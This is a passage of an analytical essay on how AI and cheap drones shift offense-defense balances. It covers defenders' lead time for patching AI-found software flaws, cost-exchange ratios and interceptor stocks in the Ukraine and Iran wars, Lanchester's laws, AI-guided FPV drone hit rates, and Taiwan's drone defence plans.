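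In software, the value of the interval depends on how fast defenders can make repairs:

flaws repaired in time = repairs per month × (lag − months before defenders start)

Suppose a new model can find 300 flaws in a company's software. The company gets access to the model two months after its release and can then repair 20 flaws a month. If weaker attackers get the same capability a year after the release, the company will have repaired 200 flaws by then, leaving 100. If they get it after three months, the company will have repaired 20, leaving 280. If the company could repair flaws twice as fast, it would fix all 300 in the first case, but 260 would still remain in the second.

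Defenders may start late for reasons they cannot control. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers do not always notice a dangerous capability before release, and some capabilities become apparent only when the public, including potential attackers, can use the model. They recommend that large developers test for such capabilities early and share what they find with governments. Defenders also need access to the restricted model, or the interval benefits only its developer and a few selected customers.

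Defenders appear to use AI in this way. Google repaired a flaw in SQLite before it reached users. The rise in correct reports to Linux maintainers is broader evidence, because people who report flaws generally want them repaired. But neither example shows how many flaws remained when weaker attackers got similar tools.

When a new open-weight model appears, a tester could run it on the current version of a program and on the version that existed when the first closed model with similar ability came out. The share of flaws in the old version that are gone from the current one would directly measure how much use defenders had made of the time between the two models' releases.

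## Cost per kill and production capacity in drone warfare

Most measurements of AI in cyber conflict come from simulated networks. Figures from the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East are rougher, but they come from actual combat. Russia and Iran have sent thousands of cheap attack drones against defenders who often had only expensive missiles to stop them. Some analysts conclude that such a defender is losing because each shot costs too much. Others reply that a rich defender can afford the shots if manufacturers can make enough interceptors.

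The first group relies on the cost-exchange ratio:

cost-exchange ratio = what the defender pays to stop one weapon ÷ what the attacker paid for it

A ratio above 1 means the defender spends more than the attacker. Surf Wiki's *Cost-exchange ratio* inverts this, dividing the attacker's cost of adding one warhead by the defender's cost of offsetting it. The idea comes from Cold War missile defence. Once a single missile could carry several warheads, each new missile required dozens of new interceptors. That imbalance helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences by treaty.

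### One drone and its interceptor

The Shahed is an Iranian attack drone that Russia now builds domestically. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* prices it at $35,000, and estimates range from $20,000 to $80,000. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) says the price fell from about $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000 by 2025, as Russian output rose to thousands a month. The PAC-3, an interceptor for the American Patriot system, costs over $3 million. Just Security puts the price of the Sting, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts other drones, at about $2,500.

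According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it is standard practice for defenders to fire several interceptors at one drone or ballistic missile. Kabachynskyi writes in *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Could Shield the Middle East From Iranian Shaheds* that a ballistic missile requires two PAC-3s. The table applies these prices to a single Shahed.

| What the defender fires | Defender's cost | Price of the Shahed | Cost-exchange ratio |
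|---|---|---|---|
| One PAC-3 | $3 million | $35,000 | 86 |
| Two PAC-3s | $6 million | $35,000 | 171 |
| Two PAC-3s | $6 million | $70,000 | 86 |
| One Sting | $2,500 | $35,000 | 0.07 |
| Three Stings | $7,500 | $35,000 | 0.21 |

The choice of interceptor affects the cost ratio far more than the disputed price of the Shahed does. Ten Stings would cost less than the one Shahed they stopped. Ukraine also uses machine guns and jams satellite navigation, so its average ratio is probably much lower than the ratios in the PAC-3 rows. CSIS could not calculate that average because the Ukrainian data did not show which weapon stopped each drone.

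The ratio also leaves out what the drone would have destroyed. An article by an American air defence officer for the Modern War Institute argues that the price of an interceptor should be compared with the loss it prevents. By that standard, firing makes sense if:

reduction in the chance of a hit × value of the target > cost of the interceptors

The Global Taiwan Institute (2026) reports that an Iranian attack on a base in Saudi Arabia in March 2026 damaged an American E-3 radar aircraft worth $270 million. Two PAC-3s would be worth firing if they reduced the chance of losing such an aircraft by more than 2.2 percentage points. They would not be worth firing to save a $5 million warehouse, even if they were certain to succeed. The cost-exchange ratio is 171 in both cases. This comparison assumes that the defender can replace what it fires. If it can't, using a missile to save a radar aircraft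 may leave a city unprotected later.

### What a hit costs the attacker

CSIS also calculated the attacker's cost per target hit. Fewer than one Shahed in ten hit its target, so each hit cost Russia roughly $350,000. The Kh-22, a cruise missile, got through 94.6 per cent of the time but cost about $1 million per target. The Shahed was cheaper per target despite its low success rate, but the Kh-22 carries about 20 times as much explosive, so the Shahed cost seven times as much per kilogram delivered. An attacker might therefore prefer the missile for demolishing a large factory, but would prefer the drone for wearing down air defences every night.

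CSIS then compared the $350,000 with a $1 million interceptor and found that the defender loses over $600,000 a shot. This understates the loss, because the $350,000 pays for ten drones and firing one such interceptor at each would cost $10 million. If many of the drones shot down were decoys, there is also an error in the other direction, because real Shaheds would then have hit more often than one time in ten.

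Success rates have since varied by type of drone. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) reports Ukrainian General Staff figures showing that Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones that month, and that Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of the conventional ones but only 66 per cent of the jet-powered ones. The jet-powered drones were about three times as likely to get through, so Russia spent less on them per drone that got through if each cost less than about three times as much as a conventional one.

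The jet-powered drones also make defence more expensive. Operators of interceptor drones told the BBC that some had become too fast to catch, and a Sting's excellent cost-exchange ratio applies only to drones it can reach. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reports that fighter aircraft play a significant role in stopping the jet-powered drones.

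Ukraine's defences improved within weeks. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that Ukraine stopped 77.4 per cent of 1,126 jet-powered drones from 22 to 28 November. These percentages all come from the Ukrainian military, which has reasons to report success, and one week may not be typical.

### Stocks and factories

A defender can survive a bad ratio if it is rich enough, but only until its interceptors run out:

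days until the stock is empty = stock ÷ (interceptors fired per day − interceptors delivered per day)

The American war with Iran in 2026 is the best-documented case. The Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors During Iran War* (2026) cites CSIS's April estimates that the United States began with 2,330 Patriot interceptors and fired as many as 1,430. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts the campaign at 39 days, which would mean at most about 37 a day. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), CSIS estimated in July that 759 to 827 interceptors were left, about a third of the prewar stock.

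Production capacity was a bigger problem than money. At $4 million each, 1,500 interceptors cost $6 billion, less than half the price of an American aircraft carrier. The defence was largely successful, and Fortune (2026) reported CSIS's view that the United States could go on fighting Iran without limitations. But Lockheed Martin made only about 600 PAC-3s in 2025, fewer than two a day. If the United States had received all of them and kept firing 37 a day, the July stock would have lasted about three weeks. At the 2025 production rate, replacing 1,500 would take two and a half years, and longer if allies received a share. CSIS was more worried about a war in the western Pacific before the stock recovers.

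Outsiders' estimates of interceptor stocks are rough. In April, CSIS estimated that there were 360 interceptors for THAAD, another American missile defence system, before the war. In July, it raised that estimate to 452. The April figure was a fifth lower than the July figure.

Ukraine's supply was tighter still. Just Security reports that it used about 700 PAC-3s in four winter months of 2025 and 2026, about three and a half times as fast as Lockheed Martin made them for all its customers. UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that by late November 2026, President Zelenskyy was describing a critical shortage that cost lives. A Patriot interceptor can cost much less than the damage a ballistic missile does to a city, but only a defender with interceptors left can benefit from that. Even a wealthy defender may be unable to replace interceptors in time. IBTimes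 UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles* cites an internal analysis, reported by Bloomberg, that Qatar's Patriot stocks could last about four days at the rate it was using them. Qatar rejected the claim.

Nobody could defend against Russia's drones with Patriots alone. Firing one PAC-3 Patriot interceptor at each Shahed-type drone launched in October 2026 would have used up nearly 11 years of production at the 2025 rate. Ukraine can get cheap interceptors in much larger numbers. *Nearly 950 interceptor drones day for Armed Forces*, a report by the news site Censor.NET, puts the average supply in December 2025 at nearly 950 a day. That is about 29,000 over the month, or four and a half for every Shahed-type drone Russia launched the following October. At $2,500 each, the 29,000 interceptors would cost about as much as 25 PAC-3s.

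These supply figures do not show how many flights it takes to stop one drone. Russia can also partly get round this capacity by building faster drones. UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* quotes an aviation expert who said Russia planned to make at least 3,000 jet-powered drones a month by the end of the year. The number launched in that November week is equivalent to about 4,800 a month, so Russia had either passed the target or was using up its stock.

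Production capacity can also improve the ratio. The price of a Shahed fell by almost two-thirds as Russia expanded production, so an analyst who treats price and output as independent will underestimate how much a large producer gains.

### Lanchester's square law

Larger numbers may be worth more than their share of the budget suggests. In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations for a battle in which each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. If *x* and *y* are the numbers on each side, and each unit destroys enemies at the rate *a* or *b*:

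d*x*/d*t* = −*by*

d*y*/d*t* = −*ax*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *ax*² − *by*² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger term wins, so its fighting strength is:

strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

A force of 200 therefore matches a force of 100 whose units are four times as effective. If the units are equally effective, the larger force destroys the smaller one and has 173 units left. The larger force has more units firing, and the enemy's fire is spread over more targets. Its advantage grows as the smaller force shrinks.

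The number of units is the budget divided by the price of each, so under the law, doubling the budget or halving the price quadruples strength, while doubling the effectiveness of each unit only doubles it. An analyst who compares actors by how well each drone performs, without knowing how many drones they have, would miss the more important quantity.

The square law applies only if every unit can fire at any enemy, aims its fire, and moves on to another target after a kill. In a series of one-against-one duels, or when both sides fire blindly into an area, Lanchester's linear law applies instead. Strength then rises in proportion to numbers, so 200 units match 100 that are only twice as effective. One-way attack drones probably fit the linear law better, because they destroy themselves and cannot attack a second target. Defending drones that hover and coordinate, which Garfinkel and Dafoe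 thought might eventually saturate a defence, could come closer to the square law if they can engage repeatedly.

Historical evidence for the square law is weak. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, applied the equations to the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945 and found that they fit. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) calls this a reasonable match with American casualties. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War did not fit a single square-law battle. It did fit a series of three square-law battles, but it also fit three battles with constant casualties, so the fit is poor evidence for the law.

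In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes used daily data from two large battles of the Second World War and found that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted particularly well. Many variants fitted about equally well. The Dupuy Institute (2016), which compiled the data for these and other studies, counts nine tests in a row that failed to establish the square law. The law assumes that everyone is in range at once, which is not true of real armies, so these failures do not rule it out for a small engagement between drones. But they are a good reason not to treat the square of an estimated number of drones as a forecast.

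### Hit rates with automated guidance

AI already helps individual drones reach their targets despite jamming. Many small attack drones on the Ukrainian front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone just before impact. An automated guidance module lets the pilot select a target from several hundred metres away, then steers the drone the rest of the way without a signal.

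CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that such guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures come from interviews with people in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies. The interviewees agreed on them, but nobody had flown both kinds of drone at the same targets under the same conditions, and the companies sell the technology.

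UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that the TFL-1 module hit its target in all ten early trials, but that a Ukrainian brigade had a success rate of about 50 per cent in its first 20 combat uses. A sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent.

The module costs under $100. The table below assumes that it adds $100 to a $1,000 drone and uses the midpoint of each CSIS range, including the 30 to 50 per cent that highly skilled pilots achieve by hand.

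| Drone and pilot | Hit rate | Cost per drone | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, typical pilot | 15% | $1,000 | $6,667 |
| Manual, highly skilled pilot | 40% | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Guided, according to interviews | 75% | $1,100 | $1,467 |
| Guided, first 20 combat uses | 50% | $1,100 | $2,200 |

For a typical pilot, guidance cuts the cost per hit by a factor of 4.5 on the interview figures and 3 on the combat figures. For a highly skilled pilot, the combat figures imply a saving of only 12 per cent. Guidance therefore helps armies with few skilled pilots most, which narrows the gap between them and armies that have trained many. CSIS says soldiers can learn to use the guidance in a day or less.

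Some hits also fail to destroy the target. CSIS notes that guided drones usually reach a tank but may miss its weak points. If every hit by a skilled pilot destroyed the target but only half the guided hits did, the cost per kill would be $2,500 for the pilot and $2,933 for the guided drone, even at the 75 per cent hit rate.

By some accounts, other AI-guided drones have done worse. DW describes a report in the German newspaper *Die Welt* in which Ukrainian soldiers said that many of Helsing's HX-2 drones crashed soon after take-off or were not fit to fly, and that few hit their targets. Helsing disputes this and calls its own first results encouraging.

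The value of better guidance also depends on which of Lanchester's laws is closer to the truth. A fivefold increase in hit rate lets a force match an enemy with five times as many drones under the linear law, but only 2.2 times as many under the square law. Under either law, the gain depends on how many drones have the guidance modules. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in all. If all the drones built that year had been attack drones with the hit rates above, guidance on 10,000 would have added about 6,000 hits to the 300,000 expected without it, or 2 per cent. According to Trench Art, AI targeting spread to FPV drones on a large scale from 2025 and to longer-range drones in 2026.

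### Drones in the defence of Taiwan

Cheap attack drones can help a country defend itself against an invading force. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues complain in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that most writers on new weapons have assumed, without testing it, that these weapons favour attackers. In a war over the Taiwan Strait, the drones' expensive targets would include Chinese ships, so a low price per drone would help the defender.

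In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 paper from the research institute ISDP, Cogan and Panda assess Taiwan's use of drones against China with four indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, optimality (whether states choose the best forces and strategies open to them) and force employment. They argue that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defence by increasing China's losses, complicating its logistics and making China less certain before a war of how it would end. The advantage lasts only if Taiwan buys drones cost-effectively, can keep producing them, adapts its doctrine and overcomes Chinese countermeasures.

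Two of these conditions concern conversion efficiency and skill, but the production condition may be the hardest to meet. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a CNAS report, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) also recommend a defence built around large numbers of drones. According to their figures, as cited by California Insider, Taiwan makes 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, while Ukraine made about 4.5 million in 2025. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan* reports a proposal to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2033. At these rates, Taiwan would need at least 20 years to build that many, and Ukraine would need about 16 days.

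China can produce far more drones than Taiwan. Small Wars Journal cites an estimate that Chinese manufacturers could convert civilian factories to make almost a billion armed drones a year, but that figure is so far above Ukraine's output that it needs better support. Sam Roggeveen of Australia's Lowy Institute, quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Drones unlikely to offer Taiwan asymmetric edge over China* (2026), doubts that drones will change the military balance, since China can use them too. His objection is strongest if the two sides' drones mainly fight each other, and weaker if China still has to move troops across the strait in ships, because Taiwan does not need to match China's drone production to inflict unacceptable losses on the crossing.

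Cogan and Panda conclude that the balance in the strait is dynamic, because drones shorten the time each side has to adapt. Ukraine's experience with jet-powered drones supports this conclusion, since interceptors that worked well against one model could not catch the next. Taiwan might therefore gain more from factories that can change designs quickly than from a large stock bought years in advance, if the factories survive the opening attacks.
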